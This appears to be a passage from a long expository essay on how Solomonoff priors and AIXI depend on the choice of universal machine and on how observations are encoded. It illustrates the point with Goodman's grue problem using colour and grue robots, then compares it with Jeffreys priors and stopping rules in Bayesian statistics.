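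The problem also doesn't depend on anything special about $M$. For any history of observations, there could be a second sensor that agrees with the first up to that point and then swaps the meanings of 0 and 1. The only shared prior that guarantees agreement between agents with any such pair of sensors is the fair-coin prior, which gives each symbol probability ½ after every history and so does not allow learning. Any prior that does allow learning will therefore lead some pairs of agents with equivalent evidence to disagree.

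One might object to the first premise that a robot which knows only its stream has no opinion about emeralds. It predicts a bit, and somebody else interprets the bit as green or blue. This removes the contradiction between the robots' beliefs, but only by abandoning the claim that $M$ informs an agent about the world. Giving both robots the table above doesn't help either. The grue robot can use it to work out that its next 0 would mean a blue emerald, and the colour robot can work out that its next 0 would mean a bleen one, but the table doesn't settle which prediction to trust.

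Rathmanner and Hutter do not discuss grue by name, and their results do not show which robot is right, though they may look like a solution. For the colour robot, the hypothesis that emeralds are green until $t$ and blue afterwards gets a lower prior weight than "always green" because its description must include $t$. The grue robot can make the same calculation about "always grue". Rathmanner and Hutter also require the universal machine to be natural, meaning that it has no built-in bias towards intuitively complex strings. This requirement doesn't favour either robot, because a long run of zeros is simple on any such machine and the robots differ only in what the zeros stand for.

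Hutter limits the effect of regrouping to a constant factor, but for these two robots that factor is about $2^{29}$, so their predictions can still differ greatly. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* lists grue among the problems that still deserve investigation, because new predicates can make the grue hypothesis the simpler one.

### Does the clock give the grue sensor away?

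The colour sensor needs a light detector and a filter. The grue sensor needs the same parts, plus a clock or counter and a switch that inverts the output after $t$. This suggests that the grue robot should distrust its sensor for being complicated, and some proposals do penalize a hypothesis for the complexity of the mechanism that produces its observations.

But $M$ takes only the stream as input. Before $t$, both streams contain only zeros, with no trace of a counter, so information about the hardware has to come from somewhere else.

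Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to add such background knowledge. One is to put it before the observations, as if it were earlier data, and the other is to measure the complexity of each hypothesis given that knowledge. Suppose the grue robot receives a circuit diagram that contains the number 982,093. A program can now copy $n$ from the diagram, so specifying a switch at $t$ takes only a constant number of bits instead of 29. The robot therefore becomes less sure that the next emerald is grue.

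But if the colour robot receives the same diagram in the same code, it also becomes less sure, because the two robots again have identical strings and calculate the same $p$. To bring them into agreement, the background text must differ between them. One must read that its own sensor has a counter, and the other that its sensor has none. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that the background could include all scientific knowledge, which would make the choice of universal machine mostly unimportant. But for these robots the decisive passage would be the one about their own sensors, and somebody would have to encode it in symbols they interpret correctly.

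Goodman answered the charge of complexity by arguing that the translation works equally well in both directions. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green emerald as one that is grue if people examine it before $t$ and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a time. The two streams have the same symmetry. Inverting every bit after the first $n$ converts either stream into the other, so a single program does both conversions, and its length can't favour either robot.

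*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents the symmetry through hypotheses about emeralds. In the grue speaker's language, the ordinary hypothesis is longer, because it says that emeralds are grue until a certain date and bleen afterwards. The essay argues that if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. The grue robot's loss of 29 bits is consistent with this, but the loss comes only after $t$. Before then, nothing in the robot's stream shows that its symbols go against the grain. The essay acknowledges that computational complexity does not solve the riddle.

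The philosopher Richard Swinburne proposed a test that does not depend on definitions. People can tell whether an emerald is green without knowing the time, but to tell whether it is grue they must know whether $t$ has passed. The grue robot, however, reads a 0 or a 1 from its sensor and never has to check the time. If the test concerns what each robot can tell from its own observations, both green and grue pass. If it concerns how the sensors work, only green passes, but the reason again comes from outside the stream.

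A ban on clocks would also be too narrow, because a sensor could instead swap its symbols north of a certain latitude or above a certain temperature. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that solving the riddle for grue is not enough, because Goodman used grue only as a minimal example of a problem about science in general.

*The New Riddle of Induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that there is a neutral perspective on colour, and that an agent can't be certain it has that perspective but can consider this much more likely than not. This may well be reasonable for people, who know a lot about how their eyes work. But if the two robots have only the stream, they have the same grounds for thinking their own perspective neutral, and at most one can be right.

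### Similarity and past success

Goodman's solution was to project "green" rather than "grue" because "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it in successful predictions. This gives a community with a shared language a way to choose. But the two robots' own records favour neither word. The colour robot has seen 982,093 green emeralds and the grue robot has seen the same number of grue ones. Each has predicted its own symbol with growing confidence and has been right every time. To choose between the words, the robots would need the record of some wider community, in a language they already knew how to interpret.

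The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine appealed to similarity and natural kinds. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green emerald resembles a blue one, even if the green and blue emeralds are both grue. Green emeralds form a kind, unlike grue emeralds. Quine thought people and other animals are born with standards of similarity, and that people's standards are similar enough for them to learn the same words from the same examples.

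Quine's reply explains why people rarely run into Goodman's problem with each other. They have similar sense organs and similar innate expectations, so they are more like two colour robots than like a colour robot and a grue robot. The reply gives no reason to expect the same of agents with different sensors. If a designer gave the grue robot human standards of similarity, the robot would have to treat a 0 before $t$ and a 1 after $t$ as alike. It would then no longer be applying $M$ to its raw stream, so Quine's reply amounts to rejecting the second premise.

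Quine also asked why our innate standards should fit the rest of nature, and suggested natural selection as the reason. Animals whose standards led to bad predictions would have tended to die out. Selection can explain why we do not have grue-like standards for times that have already passed. If $t$ is still in the future, however, an animal with grue standards would until now have made the same predictions as its relatives with green standards, and survived just as well. We may still think such an animal unlikely to have evolved, because it would need some internal clock, but that argument again depends on the mechanism, which the robots can learn nothing about from their streams.

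### Random emeralds

In *Random Emeralds*, Neth gives a reason to prefer green that does not depend on which words we treat as basic. If we examine emeralds in random order, and their colours carry no information about when we will examine them, then any two orderings with the same numbers of green and blue emeralds are equally probable. Statisticians call this property exchangeability.

"All grue" requires one particular ordering, with all the green emeralds before the blue ones. If we examine ten emeralds and $t$ falls after the fifth, five green and five blue emeralds can be arranged in 252 ways, so "all grue" has a prior probability of at most 1/252. With fifty emeralds and the same $t$, the limit is 1/2,118,760. "All green" has no such limit, because emeralds that are all the same colour can be arranged in only one way.

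A grue speaker might try to run the argument in reverse, by assuming that all orderings of grue and bleen emeralds are equally probable. Neth replies with an example of two emeralds, $a$ and $b$, which are both blue with probability 0.6 and both green with probability 0.4. We examine them in random order, with $t$ between the two. If we learn that $a$ is green, we learn nothing about when we will examine it. If we learn that $a$ is grue, then it is either green and first or blue and second, and the probability that it comes second is

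$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.6.$$

Random sampling does not by itself make grue independent of the order of examination. A sceptic can still insist that grue is independent of that order and green is not. Neth accepts that the axioms of probability allow this view, but argues that holding it amounts to believing in an inexplicable link between an emerald's colour and when we examine it.

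This is a good reason for people to expect green emeralds, and a much stronger one than description length. If there are 1,964,186 emeralds and $t$ falls after the first 982,093, exchangeability limits the prior probability of "all grue" to at most about $2^{-1{,}964{,}175}$. The colour robot's $M$ gives it roughly $2^{-29}$, because a long run of zeros followed by a long run of ones has a short description. $M$ is not exchangeable, so a robot that uses it is not making Neth's assumption about colour.

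The robots also couldn't get that assumption from their streams. It concerns individual emeralds, their colours and how someone selects them, but a stream contains only symbols in order of arrival. If each robot assumed that its own symbols were exchangeable, the colour robot would treat green as independent of the order and the grue robot would treat grue that way, so they would again disagree despite sharing a prior.

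Neth writes that "To be a grue speaker does not suffice for being a grue reasoner", since a person can use the word "grue" and still believe that colour does not depend on the order in which objects are examined. A robot that applies $M$ directly to its stream cannot separate its language from its predictions in this way, because its sensor determines both the symbols it uses to record the past and the pattern it expects to continue.

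## How much the choice of machine matters

When the camera robot and the microphone robot use the same prior, each on its own stream, they predict like two agents that watch a single stream but use different universal machines. The invariance theorem limits how much predictions can differ between two machines, so it also limits how much they can differ between the robots. How useful this limit is depends on whether we choose the machines before or after the stream.

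### Fixing the machines first

Two machines' probabilities for a string can differ by a huge factor, but the upper bound on that factor does not grow with the stream, so its effect per observation shrinks towards zero. Sterkenburg states precisely that, for two fixed machines, the $t$-th roots of the two probabilities converge as the stream's length $t$ grows.

The predictions usually converge as well, because when a stream comes from a computable distribution, both machines' predictions almost surely approach the true probabilities. The same is true for any two robots if a program can convert their streams into each other bit by bit. On some exceptional sequences two Solomonoff priors never come to agree, but Neth points out that Bayesian convergence theorems in general allow such exceptions.

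A more serious weakness is that convergence isn't guaranteed by any particular time. The colour and grue robots agree in the long run, but somebody who has to bet on emerald 982,094 can't assume that they agree by then.

### Fixing the stream first

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. A million coin tosses produce a string $s$. An ordinary machine $U_{\text{nice}}$ almost certainly has no short program for $s$, so it gives $s$ a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ if its input begins with 0, and otherwise runs $U_{\text{nice}}$ on the rest of the input. $U_{\text{bad}}$ is also universal, but it gives $s$ a probability of more than ½. On any other stream it loses at most one bit more than $U_{\text{nice}}$, so its performance there would hardly reveal the difference.

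Sterkenburg concludes that the ratio between two Solomonoff priors for a given string "can be literally anything". Rathmanner and Hutter likewise accept that, for any short record and any finite continuation, we can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation.

We can do the same with sensors. Suppose a sensor inverts its $i$-th symbol whenever the $i$-th bit of the million-bit string $s$ is 1. If an ordinary sensor would have recorded $s$, this one records a million zeros. Inverting the same symbols again recovers $s$, so this is a re-encoding. For any record, however disorderly, some possible sensor would therefore have recorded a run of zeros instead. The invariance theorem still applies, but its constant here is about a million bits, as long as the record itself.

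### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior can point to convergence when critics object that it depends on the choice of machine. They can also answer the objection that it is not computable by pointing to approximations, such as a program that searches for short descriptions of the data for a fixed time and uses the best one it finds. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge.

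Let $p$ be a computable approximation that is also an ordinary probability measure. Putnam's construction, described earlier, yields a computable stream $D$ to which $p$ gives probability zero. A second approximation $p'$ has its own such stream $D'$, but $p$ may well give $D'$ a positive probability. In Neth's simplest example, $p'$ is the fair-coin prior, whose stream $D'$ is all zeros, and $p$ is a prior that is certain of all zeros.

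The convergence theorem applies only to priors that agree about which events have probability zero, and these two do not. Neth then applies Nielsen and Stewart's 2018 theorem. If $p$ gives positive probability to an event that $p'$ gives zero, then $p$ must also give positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives the two priors towards maximal disagreement.

A defender could accept only approximations that agree on what has probability zero. But each of them gives probability zero to some computable stream, so all of them would give that stream probability zero from the start, even though $M$ was supposed to be able to learn any computable pattern.

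Sterkenburg doubts that the advice to approximate $M$ has much content. For any computable predictor, we can define a universal machine and a limit on computation so that the machine emulates only that predictor within the limit. The predictor then counts as an approximation of a universal prior.

Some invariance survives approximation on average. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on one machine's mixture of hypotheses and tested on tasks drawn from another machine's prior. Let $\eta$ be the predictor's divergence from the mixture it learned, and let $c$ be the largest difference between the two machines' description lengths. The predictor's expected total error exceeds that of the second machine's own mixture by at most an amount on the order of $c + 4^c\eta$. For $c = 10$, the factor $4^c$ is about a million. For $c = 29$, roughly the length of the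 grue switch's description, it is about $3 \times 10^{17}$, so the bound is useful for a grue sensor only if the predictor matches its training mixture almost perfectly.

### A prior that keeps AIXI from exploring

All of this concerns agents that only predict. AIXI also acts, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of machine can determine almost everything AIXI does. The paper's main construction is the "dogmatic prior".

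Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, meaning a rule that picks an action after every history. It may be a foolish one, such as never moving. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments, with rewards between 0 and 1. We can then define a new environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent deviates, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.

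A program can approximate $\nu$ from below, so $\nu$ is already one of the environments in the universal mixture. Giving it extra weight produces another universal mixture:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is any small positive number. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it observes. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them therefore never change. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they stay at 100 to 1 in favour of $\nu$, however long the agent lives.

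Suppose the agent expects an average future reward of 0.02 from continuing with $\pi$:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Reward if it follows $\pi$ | Reward if it deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ | 0.990 | 0.02 | 0 |
| $\xi$ | 0.0099 | 0.02 | At most 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.02 | At most 0.0099 |

The agent follows $\pi$ after every history in which it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$, even if another action would in fact earn a reward of 1 forever. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, AIXI with this prior also gets a third of them right, which is worse than guessing.

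Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Its machine reads the first $m$ bits of a program as a key and inverts the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1. An ordinary machine then computes the result. Because the key is random, every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of observations and rewards, so every policy is optimal. They consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer.

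### Why the constant matters more to an agent that acts

The dogmatic prior is close to an ordinary one by the standard of the invariance theorem. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\xi'$ assigns every sequence of observations and rewards at least 1/200 of the probability that $\xi$ assigns it, so its log loss is at most 7.7 bits higher. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\xi'$ is a fixed multiple of $\xi$, so the two make identical predictions. If the agent deviated even once and received a reward, it would reject $\nu$ immediately, and the false belief would have added less than 8 bits to its log loss.

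A passive predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so each mistake helps correct it. An agent sees only what follows from the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, as Leike and Hutter note, but in general not the rewards of actions it avoids. A constant factor in the prior can determine which actions those are, and AIXI then gets no evidence to offset that factor.

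A sensor can create the same trap. Suppose a robot wants to keep a lamp lit. Its sensor writes 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one, but swaps the two symbols as soon as the robot moves. The robot knows how the sensor works. It has never moved, and it has received a thousand 1s. On its machine, the shortest program that fits this history prints 1s whatever the robot does, and a program that switches to 0s when the robot moves is, say, ten bits longer. So the robot considers a 1 about a thousand times as probable as a 0 if it moves. But after a move, a 1 would mean the lamp is off, so the robot stays where it is.

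A robot with an ordinary camera receives the same thousand 1s, makes the same calculation and concludes that it can safely move. The grue robot discovered its mistake at time $t$, but this one never will, because the sensor's symbols change meaning only if the robot moves.

Bad priors do less harm in some cases. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting bits because, as Leike and Hutter point out, no threat of later punishment can deter it. Bayesian agents also do well in the long run if they look further and further ahead and their hypotheses include only environments in which no mistake is permanent (ergodic Markov decision processes).

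Another remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp is a Bayesian agent that does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine is chosen. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward, and it may fall into a trap it can't escape.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality does not involve a prior, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal for a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

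Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rival policy did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would then choose different actions after some history that both can reach. We can construct an environment that replays this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action that $\pi$ chooses, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program has to store only a finite history and one action. The rival gets less reward than $\pi$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

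A robot that never moves is therefore Pareto optimal. The remaining standard, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed as a measure of intelligence, is the average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, we can choose a universal machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as we like. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine.

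### Looking for a privileged machine

These results would matter less if there were a good reason to prefer one machine, but that reason would not by itself settle how to encode observations. The colour and grue robots use the same machine and still make opposite predictions.

**The smallest machine.** We can't settle the choice by picking the smallest universal machine, because a machine's size depends on how we describe machines. Leike and Hutter discuss a related requirement, that the chosen machine and some reference machine should each be able to imitate the other after a short code. But we would still have to choose the reference machine. The requirement also does not exclude the dogmatic prior if $\pi$ is simple, since they estimate that the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one after only about 7 bits when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

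*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. The paper reports that Solomonoff had found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, and he thought a prior should have some. Neither machine would determine how observations are encoded. A string of a million zeros has the same complexity, and the smallest device that prints it has the same volume, whether the zeros stand for green emeralds or grue ones.

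In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues ran all of the roughly 25 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols, rather than choosing one. They used the frequency of each output to estimate the complexity of every string of up to 11 bits and of most strings of 12 to 16 bits. These estimates still depend on the choice of formalism and machine size.

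The camera's 0011100 and the microphone's 0010010 are both short enough for this method. But it treats them as unrelated, so it gives no reason for the robots to agree about the lamp.

Müller tried to derive the weights for such an average from the machines themselves. $U_{\text{bad}}$ can imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$ after reading a single 1, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million bits to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$. This suggests that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. After a universal machine reads one bit, it behaves on the remaining input like some machine, possibly a different one. Müller therefore considered a random walk restricted to universal machines. Each step feeds the current machine a random bit and moves to the machine it now imitates. If the walk had a stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spent at each machine could serve as that machine's weight.

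Commenters on the LessWrong post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* arrived at a similar idea, using the lengths of interpreters to measure distances between programming languages. One noted that such a walk need not have a stationary distribution.

Müller proves that a random walk among universal machines, where each step moves to a machine that the current one imitates, has no stationary distribution. In one infinite sequence of machines, each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the sequence, so a walk that enters the sequence has a positive chance of never leaving it. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus because each imitates many slightly modified copies of itself.

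Some restricted sets of machines have a stationary distribution, but applying a computable permutation to the outputs of every machine in such a set gives an equally good set with different probabilities. Müller interprets the permutation as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and argues that this ambiguity will defeat any attempt to remove the dependence on a machine. Re-encoding observations is one such renaming. If Müller is right, we can't first find the natural machine and then use it to choose an encoding, because the search for the machine is subject to the same ambiguity.

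McQueen and Müller respond by counting a statement as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. One such prediction is that after $n$ ones in a row, the probability of another one approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This removes the arbitrariness, but also most predictions about a particular next observation, because for any given $n$ some universal machine makes the run likely to end there.

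In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow rewards from −1 to 1 and suggest that a good machine should make every environment exactly as complex as its mirror image, in which all rewards have the opposite sign. To build such a machine, they begin every program with a keyword, POS or NEG. POS runs the rest of the program on the original machine, and NEG does the same but reverses the sign of every reward. Each program therefore has a counterpart of equal length that gives the opposite rewards. On the resulting measure of intelligence, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0.

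This narrows the choice less than it may seem, because the same trick can make any universal machine symmetric, including a strange one. The trick also reverses only rewards, not observations, and it assumes that someone has already chosen how to encode histories in bits.

We can extend the trick to observations, though. Let $g$ invert every bit after the first $n$, which converts the colour robot's stream into the grue robot's and back, and define

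$$M'(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}M(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}M(g(x)).$$

This is still a universal prior, and it loses at most one bit more than $M$ on any stream. It gives $n$ zeros followed by a 0 the same probability as $n$ zeros followed by a 1, so both robots assign probability ½ to the next emerald being green. They agree only because neither can use the 982,093 emeralds before $t$ to predict the next one. Guaranteeing agreement for every $t$ would again require the fair-coin prior.

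In hierarchical Solomonoff induction, Young puts a prior over the universal machines themselves, called a hyperprior, and averages their Solomonoff priors. The priors this can produce are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors, so averaging does not single one out. The result then depends on the choice of hyperprior instead of the choice of machine.

The hyperprior adds a way to learn from a collection of separate sequences. Each sequence shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well. If the collection comes from a machine to which the hyperprior gives a weight of 1/1,000, the total excess log loss is less than 10 bits, however large the collection is. A robot with records from many earlier robots of its own model could learn its sensors' encoding from that data. If the earlier robots' sensors all swapped symbols after observation 982,093, it could learn to expect the same of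 its own. But two robots with different sensors and identical records would still learn the same thing, so the method can't help with a switch that no earlier robot has reached.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that each can expect the others to choose. Each person puts what they already know into an oracle, a separate source of data that the machine can consult, along with interpreters for any other programming languages they prefer. For the two robots, a description of each robot's sensor would also go into its oracle, so they would share a machine but have different oracles. However, Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a finite oracle can equally well be built into the machine, in which case the robots would have different machines.

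## Priors in statistics that depend on the experiment

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a prior should depend on the experiment, a question similar to whether it should depend on an agent's sensors. Suppose a treatment has an unknown chance θ of succeeding on each trial. A Bayesian statistician needs a prior for θ before the first trial. The best-known rule for choosing one can give different priors to two people who want to learn the same θ but plan to collect their data differently.

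Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, published the rule in 1946. Berger (2025) calls the resulting prior the most commonly used one in objective Bayesian analysis, the branch of statistics that chooses priors by formal rules instead of personal judgement. Berger praises it for problems with one unknown quantity but warns against it for problems with several.

### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

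A uniform prior depends on how we describe the unknown quantity, even though it looks neutral. Suppose θ is the chance that a treatment succeeds. A uniform prior on θ gives a probability of ½ that θ is below ½. We could also describe the treatment by the chance of two successes in a row, which is θ². A uniform prior on θ² gives a probability of ¼ that θ is below ½.

Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same answer under either description. It uses Fisher information, which measures how well an experiment can be expected to distinguish a value of θ from its neighbours:

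$$I(\theta) = \sum_x p(x \mid \theta)\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(x \mid \theta)\right)^2.$$

Here $p(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the result $x$, and the sum runs over every result the experiment could produce. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, so it gives more weight to values of $\theta$ that the experiment can distinguish more finely.

By the chain rule, relabeling θ as φ multiplies $\sqrt{I}$ by $|d\theta/d\varphi|$, and a probability density changes by the same factor. Applying the rule to θ² therefore gives the same prior as applying it to θ, written in a different variable, and θ is below ½ with probability ½ in both cases.

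The rule does depend on when the experiment stops. For a single trial, the Fisher information is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, multiply this by the expected number of trials to get the information in the whole experiment. If the number of trials is fixed, the multiplier is a constant and has no effect on the prior. If the experiment continues until the $r$-th success, the expected number of trials is $r/\theta$, and the prior gains a factor of $1/\sqrt{\theta}$:

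$$\pi_{\text{fixed}}(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}, \qquad \pi_{\text{stop}}(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}.$$

The second prior favours small values of θ because the experiment lasts longer, and so provides more information, when successes are rare. It is also improper, meaning that its total weight is infinite. This does no harm after the first success, because the posterior is then an ordinary probability distribution, but the prior cannot be used to predict the trials before that.

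### Three successes in twelve trials

Suppose one laboratory decides to run 12 trials, and another decides to stop at its third success. Both record the same results, 001000010001, where 1 is a success.

The first laboratory's probability of getting three successes in 12 trials was $220\,\theta^3(1-\theta)^9$, because there are 220 ways to place the successes. The second laboratory's probability of stopping at the twelfth trial was $55\,\theta^3(1-\theta)^9$, because its last trial had to be a success, which leaves 55 ways to place the other two. The constants cancel in Bayes' rule, so each laboratory multiplies its own prior by $\theta^3(1-\theta)^9$.

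The posteriors are beta distributions. Beta($a$, $b$) has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and a mean of $a/(a+b)$.

| | Twelve trials planned | Stop at third success |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys posterior | Beta(3.5, 9.5) | Beta(3, 9.5) |
| Mean, or chance that the next trial succeeds | 3.5/13 = 0.269 | 3/12.5 = 0.240 |
| Probability that θ is above ½ | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| p-value for θ = ½ against smaller values | 0.073 | 0.033 |

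The last row comes from a standard significance test, which *Principles for statistical Inference* works out for the same data. The p-value is the probability, if θ were ½, of a result at least as suggestive of a smaller θ as the one observed. At the usual 5% threshold, the second laboratory would reject θ = ½ and the first would not. If both laboratories instead began with a uniform prior for θ, both would reach the same posterior, Beta(4, 10), with a mean of 0.286.

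The disagreement between the Jeffreys posteriors fades as data accumulate. With 300 successes in 1,200 trials, the means would be 0.2502 and 0.2499.

Kass and Wasserman point out in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996) that the order of the data can matter too. Suppose a laboratory runs 12 trials with three successes and then continues until one more success, which takes four more trials. If it starts from the Jeffreys prior for the first stage and updates on both, its posterior mean for θ is 4.5/17, or 0.265. If it had reversed the stages and started from the Jeffreys prior for the new first stage, the mean would be 4/16.5, or 0.242.

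### Lindley's objection

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of θ. According to the likelihood principle, this function contains all the evidence that an experiment provides about θ, and multiplying it by a constant does not change that evidence. The two laboratories' likelihoods differ only by a factor of four, so under this principle the laboratories should draw the same conclusions about θ.

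Bayesians who keep their prior fixed automatically obey the likelihood principle. *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking* (2026) explains that they need not adjust their analysis for a rule that stops the experiment when the data look favourable. Jeffreys's rule violates the principle because it uses Fisher information, which averages over every result the experiment could have produced, and the two designs have different possible results.

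Not everyone accepts the likelihood principle. Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would go wrong in repeated use, which depends on the stopping rule. *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2025) discusses a case in which a coin toss decides which of two measuring instruments a scientist uses. It accepts that the scientist should report the precision of the instrument actually used, but denies that this commits anyone to the likelihood principle. Mayo (2024), in *in case you want to binge read the strong likelihood principle*, calls the issue "still mired in controversy".

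Jeffreys thought the chance θ represented something real. The British statistician Dennis Lindley, who had attended his lectures in 1946–47, therefore argues in *Comment* (2009) that "ignorance of it should not depend on how it was to be studied". This objection can persuade even somebody who doubts the general principle. Lindley found Jeffreys's mistake surprising because Jeffreys had himself condemned significance tests for taking account of results that did not occur.

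An earlier version of the objection is closer to the case of two robots. It appears in Lindley's comments on *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), a dialogue with the statistician José Bernardo. Lindley imagines two statisticians who are interested in the same θ and begin with the same knowledge, but have different kinds of data. A rule that derives the prior from the model of the data will typically give them different priors. Lindley proposed starting instead from what they know about the real quantity, which is the same for both.

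### Bernardo's reply

Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979. Roughly, a reference prior maximizes how much we expect to learn about the quantity of interest from endless repetitions of an experiment, measured by the divergence between the prior and the posterior. With one continuous unknown and some regularity conditions, this gives the Jeffreys prior, so the two laboratories would again use different priors.

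In *Reference Analysis* (2005), Bernardo replies to Lindley by agreeing that genuine beliefs about a quantity should not depend on the design of the experiment. But he denies that a reference prior describes anybody's beliefs. It is used to work out what we could conclude if we knew very little about the quantity compared with what we could learn from this particular experiment, so the question changes with the experiment. Scientists can publish the answer as a common standard and compare it with the conclusions they reach from their own priors, which stay the same whatever the design.

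Jeffreys came to hold a similar view. Kass and Wasserman recount that in his early work he thought a proposition had only one correct probability given the data, but that he later compared choosing a prior to choosing units of measurement, which international agreement could settle.

A prior that depends on the experiment has a practical advantage. In large samples, the Jeffreys prior for a single unknown gives one-sided intervals whose stated probability is close to how often they contain the true value over repeated experiments. That frequency depends on the experiment's design, so a prior chosen to make the two match must depend on the design too.

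Responding to the dialogue, the statistician Philip Dawid raised the further difficulty that reference priors depend on the quantity of interest, so the resulting probabilities need not be consistent with each other. In an example of Bernardo's, all 225 turtles in a random sample from an island have a certain feature. Suppose the island has 10,000 turtles. If the quantity of interest is how many of them have the feature, the reference prior is uniform over the possible numbers, and the probability that all of them have it is 226/10,001, or about 2%. If the quantity of interest is whether all of them have it, the same sample gives a probability of about 99.6%.

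Bernardo replied that Dawid's argument would be devastating if reference priors were supposed to describe beliefs. That is a reasonable defence of a standard for scientific reports, but somebody who has to bet on whether all the turtles have the feature can't use both numbers. Bernardo agreed that a decision requires a single prior, and suggested using several reference priors to check what that prior implies.

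Bunouf and Lecoutre (2006) offer a stronger defence in *Bayesian priors in sequential binomial design*, arguing that the stopping rule is part of the evidence available before sampling, so the prior should reflect it. This is plausible if the experimenter chose the design based on what they knew about θ. But suppose the choice between the two laboratories' designs was made by a coin toss, which gives no information about θ. A statistician who applies Jeffreys's rule after the toss will get one of the two priors above. One who applies it before the toss will get a third, because the expected number of trials is then 6 + 1.5/θ. If these priors represent beliefs about θ, Lindley is right that something is wrong.

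### From experiments to observation channels

The Jeffreys prior depends on sensor noise much as it depends on the stopping rule. Suppose a lamp has an unknown chance θ of being on each second, independently of the other seconds. With a perfect camera, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of about 20% that θ is below 0.1. If the camera misreports one second in ten, that probability falls to about 13%. Lindley's objection applies directly, because nobody has learned anything about the lamp.

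It does not apply to $M$ in the same way, because $M$ does not average over possible data. If both laboratories feed their results to $M$ as 001000010001, they get the same probability that the next trial succeeds, whatever their stopping rules.

A closer statistical relative of $M$ is the prior for positive integers that Jorma Rissanen derived in 1983 from the theory of efficient codes. As Kass and Wasserman describe it, the integer $n$ gets probability $2^{-L(n)}$, where

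$$L(n) = \log_2 n + \log_2\log_2 n + \dots + \log_2 2.865,$$

and the sum keeps only the positive terms. For 982,093, the number of emeralds examined before the grue sensor switches, $L$ is about 29 bits, almost exactly the length of the code used earlier. The definition does not mention an experiment. However, the prior depends on which number we choose to record. If the third success comes on trial 12, there have been nine failures. Rissanen's prior gives 12 a probability of 0.0044 and 9 a probability of 0.0073, even though the two numbers describe the same outcome.

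Jeffreys's rule avoids this problem, since relabelling the results doesn't change their probabilities or the Fisher information. If the colour and grue robots both assume that each emerald independently has the same unknown chance θ of being green, they will derive the same Jeffreys prior from their different streams. After 982,093 green emeralds, both will be almost certain that the next one is green. But they agree only because they share a model in which the chance of green, rather than grue, is constant.

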